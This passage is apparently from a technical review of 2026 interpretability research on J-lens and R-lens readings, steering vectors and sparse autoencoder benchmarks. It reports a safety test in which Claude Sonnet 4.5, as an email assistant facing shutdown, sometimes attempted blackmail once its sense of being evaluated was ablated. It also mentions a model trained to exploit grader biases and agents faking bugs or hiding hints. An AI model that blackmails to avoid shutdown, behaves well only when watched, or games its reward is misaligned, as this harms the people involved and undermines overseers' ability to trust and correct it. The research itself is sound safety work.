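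*J-Lens* (2026), a failed replication, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers of the small version and 22 of 23 layers of the medium version. This doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens worse at this task. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, which is more of a problem because its average includes effects on later positions.

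The replication shows that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's output poorly. It didn't test whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts, and it didn't swap or ablate any, so it doesn't show whether the lens's directions have the effects in GPT-2 that they have in Claude. Using more text didn't improve the predictions, but leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the correct token's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. This suggests that unusual activations at the start of a passage can badly distort the average.

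### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, most J-lens readings made no sense. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether these layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, suspected the lens, because errors can build up as the gradient passes back through many layers. Their R-lens keeps the forward run unchanged but modifies the gradient in three ways:

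- It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant.
- The feed-forward blocks use an activation function of the form xσ(x). The R-lens treats σ(x) as a constant, so the slope is simply σ(x).
- Where a block multiplies two values, it halves the gradient to each. For 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each value by its ordinary gradient gives 6 twice, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients gives the correct total of 6.

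The R-lens often found concepts in much earlier layers than the J-lens did. In a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens read "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14. This advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested.

With these modifications, the R-lens no longer computes the true slope, so a better reading may not mean that the direction has more influence. Blank and colleagues therefore ablated the directions for the intermediate concepts in 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, ablating R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than ablating J-lens directions. This suggests that the early layers contain usable concepts and that much of the noise came from the J-lens.

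### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so some combination of J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation at all. To separate what the lens captures from the rest, Gurnee and colleagues limit the number of vectors. The J-space is the set of activations of the form

a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

where v₁ to vₖ are any k of the J-lens vectors, and k is usually 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, which they find approximately with a greedy search.

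Suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k = 1. The activation (3, 4) is in the J-space because it is five times the third vector. The activation (4, 3) is not, and its J-space component is (2.88, 3.84). With k = 2, the J-space would also include (4, 3), which equals 4(1, 0) + 3(0, 1).

The J-space resembles an SAE's dictionary, but its directions come with names and are derived from their effect on the output rather than from reconstructing activations. The J-space also leaves out most of the activation. In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions did. J-lens readings were most useful between layers 38 and 92, after which they mostly gave the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call these middle layers a workspace and relate them to a theory of conscious access in humans.

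### Swapping one concept for another

To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute the activation's two coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. If c′ is c with its two entries exchanged, the edit is

h ← h + V(c′ − c)

For example, if the directions for "spider" and "ant" are the first two axes, swapping the values along them changes (3, 0.5, 7) to (0.5, 3, 7). Unlike an interchange intervention, this swap uses no values from a second input, so it needs no matched text. However, it may create a combination of values that the model never produces.

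Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in its activations changed the answer to "6", although neither animal appears in the prompt. On 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are strong because random damage to the activations would seldom produce one particular wrong answer.

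Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the vector for "spider" already contained some of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Nanda found this evidence convincing for Claude, but for some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, he found that swapping the intermediate concept was about as effective as swapping the answer.

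Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They derived concept directions from differences in mean activations, without using the lens, and split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder. In the naming test, the task was to think of an item in a category and then name it. A trial counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. For the two-step questions, the new answer had to be the most likely one.

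| Swapped part | Success in naming an item | Success in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component contained only 6–7% of the concept direction's variance in the naming test and about 10–15% in the two-step questions. Its success in naming is partly expected, because the lens selects directions that make the model output particular words. The two-step questions are better evidence, since the model never outputs the intermediate answer. The remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6% when its effects couldn't enter the J-space, so most of its influence seems to pass through the J-space in later layers.

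A concept can also be readable in the J-space without influencing the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish and other languages. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was among the top readings in both cases, so the researchers couldn't have told from the reading alone which answers depended on it.

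### Concepts without a single token

A J-lens vector exists only for a concept named by a single token. "Blackmail" is several tokens in Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, so the lens can show only the fragment "black". This limit may explain some of the failed swaps. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 192 trials. They got the intended answer in 76 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model might process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number words.

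The R-lens has the same limitation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the lens can change which directions stand out but keeps the same vocabulary.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the problem with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear. If μ_w is the mean activation at the end of those passages, the word's vector is

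(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and λ is a small constant. If activations were normally distributed and the probability of the word depended only on the activation, this vector would be proportional to the average gradient of that probability. Since neither condition holds exactly, the template lens has some of the weaknesses of regression and sometimes gives the final answer too early. It does work for longer words, though. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names didn't.

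The vocabulary also affects what the J-lens can find. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for short Chinese phrases, and Nanda and his colleagues noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readings for ambiguous sentences. Subtracting these tokens' directions made the model worse at working out the context. This preliminary finding suggests that models represent abstract steps that an English vocabulary would miss.

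### Ablating the strongest concepts

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every input token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores for multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Scores for grade-school math fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own output.

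The J-lens may therefore be poorly suited to studying a sentiment classifier. The classifier's prediction may depend on activations outside the J-space even if the lens's readings include words such as "negative".

### Removing the representation of being evaluated

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to study a safety test that measures whether a model resorts to blackmail. In the test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While the model was still reading the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

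The researchers chose about 30 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ablated their directions in the middle layers at every position. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| Measure | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

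The model still refused to use blackmail in 93% of the ablated runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong. The authors conclude that recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one.

Nanda considers this result confounded. The ablation might just have stopped the model from writing words such as "fictional", and a model that hasn't written that the scenario is a test will reason differently from then on. He still expects some real effect, because the unablated model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce the 7% blackmail rate of the ablated runs, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 independent runs would be about 2%. The ablation therefore probably did more than suppress certain words, though it may also have damaged the model's reasoning in other ways.

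In another experiment, with a better control, Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The model then became more honest even when nobody interrupted it. On a test with transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the fine-tuned model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so general damage from the ablation probably doesn't explain the increase. On a second test, the ablation made both models more deceptive, so that evidence is less clear.

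Nanda thinks the lens is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He was impressed by its readings from a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit the biases of the system grading its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readings even for ordinary prompts, but never appeared for a normally trained model. He still expects false positives and wants data on how common they are.

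A comment on Nanda's review reports one such test, on a Qwen2.5-7B model that sometimes followed hints in its prompts without saying so. A detector based on the J-lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for one that only counted words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

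## Why the same concept has different effects in different contexts

The J-lens averages a direction's effect over many contexts, which can hide large differences in that effect. The same push along a direction can promote a concept in one sentence, do nothing in another and suppress it in a third. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains these differences by splitting the effect in each context into three factors.

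### Three factors in one effect

Shafran and Geva measure a concept at the model's output, as the total probability P of a list of words that express it. A list for refusal might include "cannot" and "won't". Adding a small vector v to the activation h changes the logit of word b by approximately

w_b = (Jv)_b

where J is the Jacobian from h to the logits in this one context. The softmax then converts changes in logits into changes in probability:

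change in p_b ≈ p_b(w_b − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of all the logit changes, weighted by the words' current probabilities. A word gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average. Let r_b be 1 for words on the list and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the listed words gives

change in P ≈ Σ_b r_b p_b(w_b − w̄) = cov(r, w)

where the covariance also weights each word by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

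change in P ≈ sd(w) × sd(r) × corr(r, w)

Shafran and Geva call sd(w) the capacity. It is close to zero if the direction has little effect on the later layers in this context. They call sd(r) the responsiveness, and it equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when P is 50%, but only 0.1 when P is 1% and 0.01 when P is 0.01%. It also falls towards zero as P approaches 100%, because P then has little room to rise. The correlation is the alignment, which is high if the push mainly raises the logits of the concept's words and negative if it mainly raises those of competing words.

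For example, suppose a film review has reached "The directing was", and the next word could be "clumsy" (probability 0.2), "superb" (0.7) or "slow" (0.1). The concept is clumsiness, and only "clumsy" is on its list. A push of length 1 would raise the logit of "clumsy" by 1 and that of "slow" by 2. The capacity is 0.663, the responsiveness is 0.4 and the alignment is 0.452, so their product is 0.12. A push a tenth as long should therefore raise the probability of "clumsy" by about 0.012, and the exact increase is 0.0119.

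Suppose "superb" has a probability of 0.1 and "slow" has 0.7 in another review, but the push changes the logits by the same amounts as before. Capacity and responsiveness stay the same, but alignment becomes −0.452 and the product becomes −0.12. "Clumsy" loses probability even though its logit rises, because the logit of "slow" rises more. The average effect over the two reviews is zero.

Shafran and Geva illustrate the factors with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They took a difference-in-means direction for "green" and calculated how much a push along it at each token would raise the probability of "green" as the next word. Responsiveness is the same for every token, because the output they measure doesn't change. Capacity was highest at the last token, more than three times as high as at earlier ones. But a push at the word "green" had 3.2 times the effect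 of a push at the last token, because alignment was 0.88 at "green" and only 0.14 at the last token. By these figures, capacity was about twice as high at the last token as at "green", so the threefold difference presumably describes other tokens.

### Testing the factors

The experiments covered 50 concepts and four models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once with no concept. A concept's word list contains every token that appeared in its training completions but never in the completions with no concept.

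Capacity also predicts how much a push changes the whole output. A push of length α along a unit direction should produce a KL divergence of about ½α² times the squared capacity. Shafran and Geva compared this prediction with the actual divergence for 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the two agreed closely. They then counted the directions to which the output is sensitive. If λᵢ is the squared capacity along the i-th principal direction of sensitivity, the effective number is

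(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

which is ten if ten directions are equally sensitive and close to one if a single direction dominates. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. Many more directions than that matter overall, because the sensitive ones change with the context.

Researchers tested responsiveness by steering the model with pushes large enough to change the output noticeably but small enough to keep the text fluent. About 94.5% of the probability that moved to other tokens went to the 2.5% of the vocabulary that was already most likely. Random directions produced the same pattern, so the limit comes mainly from the context. The limit is still fairly loose, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens.

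To compare alignment across contexts, the direction that would best promote each concept was calculated in each of eight neutral texts. In the early layers, the best directions for one concept in different texts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, their cosine similarity still stayed below 0.2 for most of the models. The best direction from one text, when used in another, had less than 10% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones. The word lists may exaggerate this difference. An ordinary word gets onto a list if it happens to be missing from a few hundred neutral sentences, so the best direction in a text may mostly promote whichever stray word is likely there.

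Shafran and Geva also measured all three factors in 16,000 passages of web text and steered with each concept's difference in means. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. The increase in the concept's probability was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, the concept became less likely on average.

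Some of this follows from the arithmetic, because the effect is a product that shrinks when one factor shrinks, and alignment is the only factor that can be negative. The experiment also shows that real edits follow the first-order formula, and that in some ordinary text a standard concept direction shifts predictions away from the concept it is meant to represent.

In a more demanding test, Shafran and Geva used the product to decide where to steer. At each step of writing a text, they computed the product for every earlier position and steered only the quarter with the highest values. Another language model graded the texts for fluency and use of the concept. Steering the highest quarter scored better than steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. Steering the lowest quarter scored 15.5% worse than steering a random quarter.

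### Causal probes

A linear probe can rely on directions that help it detect a concept but have little capacity. On average over the models, difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions. Shafran and Geva's causal probe excludes the low-capacity directions during training:

1. For each training text, measure the sensitivity of the next output and up to seven later ones to every direction in the activation, then average the results over all the texts.
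2. Keep the 128 directions with the highest average sensitivity.
3. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept, and after every update project its weights back into the space those 128 directions span.

The median steering score rose by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Most of the gain came from stronger expression of the concept rather than more fluent text.

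This is good evidence that ordinary probes include directions the model barely uses. It is weaker evidence that causal probes are a good steering method, because they often did no better than difference in means, which needs no Jacobians. None of the baselines was a probe restricted to another 128 directions, such as the leading principal components, so part of the gain may come from giving the probe fewer dimensions.

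The result also implies that the sensitive directions overlap to some extent between contexts, even though the effective directions depend on context. A causal probe is a single fixed direction, drawn from a subspace averaged over many texts, and it still improved steering on new openings.

### How consistent an SAE latent's effects are

Ablating an SAE latent always changes the activation along the same decoder direction, but later layers may turn that change into different outputs in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B with three kinds of SAE. For each text that activates a latent, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, with and without the latent, and recorded the change in every logit. They rescaled each text's vector of logit changes to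 length one and looked for a pattern across texts. The simplest pattern is a single shared direction, which would give most pairs of vectors a high cosine similarity.

Some latents were chosen because swapping them helps change the country the model associates with a city. Others were chosen because they were active in at least 90% of the examples of a task whose answer depends on the prompt, such as repeating the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words. The table leaves out latents with fewer than eight usable texts.

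| Latents | Number tested | One shared direction | A few shared dimensions | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-dependent tasks, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |
| City and country, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| City and country, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| City and country, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

The latents for prompt-dependent tasks had large effects, even though those effects followed no consistent pattern. Ablating nine of them in the TopK SAE lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. The variation makes sense for a task such as copying, where a latent that helps should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its effect on the correct answer could be the same every time, even though its effects on the vocabulary have no common direction.

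The variation among the city and country latents is more surprising, because we might expect a latent for France to promote the same words everywhere. But the comparison gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, even very unlikely ones. A latent that always raised the logit for "France" by the same amount would fail the test if it also changed thousands of irrelevant logits in varying ways. Only 14 of the 10,632 city and country latents showed complete reversals, with effects that lay along one line but pointed in opposite directions in different contexts. The study covers one layer of one small model, so the proportions could differ in other layers or models.

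### Forecasting side effects

It would help to know in advance which directions will behave predictably. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried to predict this for 300 sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in each of four models. It measured a latent's stability as the average absolute cosine similarity between its effect on the logits in each text and its mean effect. It measured a latent's collateral as the number of later SAE latents that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

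The forecasts used properties that Duan could compute without steering, such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to those of other latents, how often the latent is active alongside others, and how strongly its direction directly affects the logits. Duan fitted a regression on some latents, used it to rank the rest, and then steered the best- and worst-ranked groups on new texts.

| Model | Stability, best and worst | Collateral, best and worst |
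|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.43, 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.21, 0.28 |

The forecasts identified more stable latents only in the two smallest models. They identified latents with less collateral in Llama, but the reduction in collateral was very small in Gemma. The most useful property also differed between models, so anyone using this method on a new model would first have to steer a sample of its latents. Even the best-ranked latents in Gemma and Llama had a stability of about 0.2, so their effect in a typical text was nearly perpendicular to their average effect.

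Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness or concision, and had another model grade the answers on 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and graded behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the grades by only about 0.007 points.

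The side effects of steering were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity of two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot correctly predict both effects in such a pair. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

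Ong and colleagues therefore treated the behaviour they steered and the behaviour they measured differently. If v is the steering vector for one behaviour and r is a probe for another at a later layer, the forecast is

r·(Wv)

where W is a linear map that predicts later activations from earlier ones. They fitted W and the probes to unsteered text. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the commoner sign. That is useful for deciding what to check before steering, but it leaves many mistakes. Replacing Wv with the shift that steering actually produced improved the forecasts only slightly, so most of the error came from the probes.

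These forecasts are for average effects across 96 prompts of six kinds. They can indicate that steering towards concision tends to reduce explanation, but not that it will increase explanation for a particular question.

### Opposite effects and general directions

Opposite effects can cancel in a signed average, as they do for the two reviews above. Reporting the shares of texts with positive and negative effects would reveal this. It would require no extra runs, because measuring the exact average already requires an edit for each text.

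Real steering vectors have mixed effects across inputs. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, cite earlier work in which steering had the opposite of its usual effect on 3% to 50% of inputs, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

A concept can have a general direction even if the best direction for each text transfers poorly to other texts. Suppose the effect of a push is its dot product with (1, 3, 0) in one text and with (1, 0, 3) in another. These are also the best directions for the two texts, and their cosine similarity is only 0.1. Each has only 10% of the best possible effect in the other text, but a push along (1, 0, 0) has 32% of the best possible effect in both. Shafran and Geva's transfer test used directions from single texts, so it may underestimate how well a direction averaged over many texts would transfer.

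Several results suggest that general directions exist. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) estimated directions from cues that make a statement in the prompt seem more authoritative, such as a credible source or cited evidence. A direction estimated from one kind of cue also made Qwen and Llama follow the prompt more with other kinds of cue, and its effect was much larger than that of a random direction. First-person confidence was an exception. In Qwen, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" barely affected the model's behaviour, and the resulting direction had little effect. All these comparisons used the same task about colours, so they show that a direction can generalise across wordings but don't test whether it generalises across tasks.

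How well a direction generalises also depends on the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how directly the output layer can decode a concept. Across 24 families of concepts in five models, this score had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared the activation differences from individual training pairs with their average, which is the steering vector. When the differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer inputs. Researchers can check this with little extra computation, because they already collect these activations to build the vector.

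Steering vectors that work more consistently across contexts may have weaker effects. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) built two kinds of steering vector from the outputs of attention heads and tested versions taken from English questions, French questions and multiple-choice questions. "Function vectors" had larger effects, while "concept vectors" had smaller effects that depended less on the format.

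A direction's effect can be reversed in general, not just in some contexts. Torop and colleagues found directions in attention heads that detect a concept accurately but, on average across inputs, suppress it when added. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B detected the concept with an AUC of 0.97 but had the wrong effect at every usable steering strength. To find such directions without generating text, they steered one head and checked whether later heads that detect the concept then detected more or less of it. This identified reversed directions with 82% accuracy. Flipping the sign of the flagged directions improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. Averaging over texts is the right way to find this kind of reversal because the error is in the direction's sign, not in the choice of context.

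The average effect is the right measure for choosing a vector to steer many conversations. But to explain why a classifier classified one review as negative, a researcher has to test the edit on that review, because its effect there may be the opposite of the average.

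## Checking discovered concepts against known answers and controls

Editing one review can show that a direction changes the prediction, but not that the direction represents the concept in its label. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the direction against. Explanations may help people guess a model's answers, as in the HI-Concept human study, without showing them what the model used. Researchers therefore look for cases where they know part of the answer, such as the effect of rewriting a text or the features they built into an artificial model. They also run controls to measure how large an effect the same procedure finds for something other than the concept.

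### Rewritten reviews

One known answer is how much a model's prediction changes when the concept is changed in the text itself. The dataset *CEBaB* (2022) contains restaurant reviews that crowdworkers rewrote to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service. A researcher can run a classifier on both versions to measure the real effect of the change, then compare it with the effect that an explanation method predicts.

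Suppose that turning praise for the food into a complaint lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.4, a real effect of −0.5. If editing the activations along a "food" direction lowers it only to 0.8, the estimated effect is −0.1 and the error is 0.4.

The test covers only concepts that people can change by rewriting a text, and a rewrite seldom changes just one thing. For example, adding a complaint about the food may make the whole review sound angrier. A large error also doesn't prove that the direction is wrong, because rewriting the text changes more of the activations than editing them along that direction does.

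### Attributes of cities

The RAVEL benchmark (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. Suppose a researcher takes the part of the activation thought to carry a city's continent and copies it from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) calls these two requirements Cause and Isolation, and trains a version of DAS on the sum of a loss for each. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a similar test for SAEs that ablates latents and checks both the target attribute and a second one.

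*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes part of RAVEL and compares methods on the same models, prompts and swaps. Half of the RAVEL prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about a different one. DAS learned its own directions from labelled swaps. The other methods used a learned mask to select which neurons (here, single coordinates of the activation), SAE latents or principal components to swap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B, both averaged over layers and at the best layer.

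| Swapped part | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 75, 83 | 58, 64 | 63, 70 |
| Selected neurons | 68, 80 | 53, 59 | 58, 64 |
| Selected SAE latents | 64, 72 | 50, 57 | 55, 57 |
| Selected principal components | 62, 74 | 48, 54 | 53, 57 |
| Whole activation | 53, 62 | 47, 53 | 47, 57 |

Leaving the model unedited would score about 50%, because half of the prompts call for no change. The SAE latents were therefore only slightly better than no edit for country and language. In Gemma-2-2B, they matched the neurons at the best layer for continent and language but did worse for country. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than plain neurons for this purpose.

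DAS had an advantage because it learned its directions from the same kind of swap that the test uses. The masks for neurons and SAE latents were also trained on labelled swaps, though, which makes that comparison fairer. The comparison still covers only attributes that somebody named in advance, so it doesn't test the main attraction of an SAE, which is that it might find concepts nobody thought of.

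*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports better scores on RAVEL from a later competition. One team added non-linear functions to DAS during training, and its best-layer scores in Llama rose to 89% for continent and 79% for both country and language. The organisers warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't have, the problem that Sutter and colleagues demonstrated. The simpler of the team's two versions did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but repeating the search on a randomly initialised model would be a stronger check.

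These benchmarks specify what the model should answer after a swap, but they don't establish that the model contains the variable being tested. When the variable was whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, no method scored above 44% in Gemma or 65% in Llama, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable. A high score can also mislead, since a learned direction may change the answer through a pathway that is inactive on real inputs.

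The score for doing nothing can vary widely even within one task. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports results for name completion in GPT-2 small. Swapping the position of the repeated name should change the answer, and doing nothing was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 40.5% for a random subspace, 79.0% for DAS and 80.1% for the paper's own method. Swapping the whole output of the same attention heads scored 77.2%, so the learned subspaces added little. Swapping the identity of the repeated name should leave the answer unchanged. Doing nothing scored 100% on this variable, so a near-perfect score would not be evidence that a method had found it.

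### Detection and steering on the same concepts

AxBench, the benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests detection and steering on the same concepts, which it takes from machine-written labels for SAE latents in Gemma-2 models. In the steering test, the model follows ordinary instructions while the researcher steers it towards a concept. Another language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

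score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but the score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. So a method can't score well by mentioning baseball in every sentence and ignoring the question.

Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines steered better than SAEs and that prompting worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen note that comparing SAEs with prompting may seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas the original SAE baseline used one strength for all latents, so better labels don't fully explain the differences between the two papers' scores.

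*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (July 2026) found that edits to just 64 neurons steered about as well as dense directions. If such different edits can produce the same concept, successful steering doesn't show which representation the model normally uses. *Retrieval is Enough* (July 2026) found that methods that detected concepts better also steered better. But it tested only ten concepts and reported the best score for each one, which favours methods whose results vary a lot with steering strength.

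### Artificial models with known features

Researchers who generate synthetic activations can choose the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct sparsity and number of latents.

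When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, a TopK SAE, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE found 43% of the true directions and the others found 7–9%, mostly those of the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance in this second case, so you couldn't tell from the variance explained which SAE had found the most true directions.

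That experiment tests whether an SAE finds the features but includes no later layers that could use them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a tiny network that compresses its 32 input features into eight dimensions and then rebuilds them. The network learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs on the compressed activations and matched each feature with the latent whose direction was most similar, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a match.

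Bal then tested each match by giving the network an input with only one active feature and ablating the matching latent (setting it to zero). The score was the drop in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs, so a score of 1 means the ablation affected the intended feature no more than the others on average. For the better of two SAEs, all 22 features had a match, and the median score in the final run was 133.8.

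Two of those matches had no effect when Bal ablated them, despite cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In each case, the network had stored two features in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE had learned one latent for both. A latent's value can't be negative, so it was active for one feature and never for the other. It therefore couldn't be used to detect the second feature, but adding a negative multiple of its direction was very effective at producing that feature, with scores of 203 and 310.

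An error in the first version of the steering code had hidden this kind of effect. The matching step ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, and the code always added a positive multiple of the direction. In one test model, the latent's weight on its feature was −0.82, and the output passed through a ReLU. Adding +1 gave max(0, −0.82) = 0, so the code measured no effect even though the latent controlled the feature. Adding −1 would have given 0.82. Bal caught the error because the correct answer for this model was known. Anyone who finds no effect should first run the same code on a case where an effect must exist.

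In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 features (77%) were inert, meaning that the nearest matching latent never activated for them. The paper's abstract reports this as up to 77% of the features that passed the cosine test, but the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In a later run, 3 of the 18 features that passed (17%) were inert. The share of features that passed rose from about 11% to 82% between the two runs, so results for this SAE are unstable.

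Bal also tried the procedure on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. With so few matches, the 95% confidence interval for the inert share runs from below 1% to 58%. The median ablation score was just 1.63. One latent was the nearest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that the nearest latent may have little to do with the concept.

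Real interventions can also fail to recover a known answer. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to complete names using a known set of connections, then measured how well each method distinguished those connections from the rest. The best gradient-based method had an AUC of 0.81. Intervening on each connection separately gave an AUC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 from a random ranking. They suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effect of changing one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing several together.

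### Automated researchers

AI agents can now search for a concept themselves. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT with 131,072 latents. The agents wrote their own test texts, saw which latents these activated, and submitted the latent they thought best represented the concept. The benchmark had 20 concepts, and ten agents each made three attempts.

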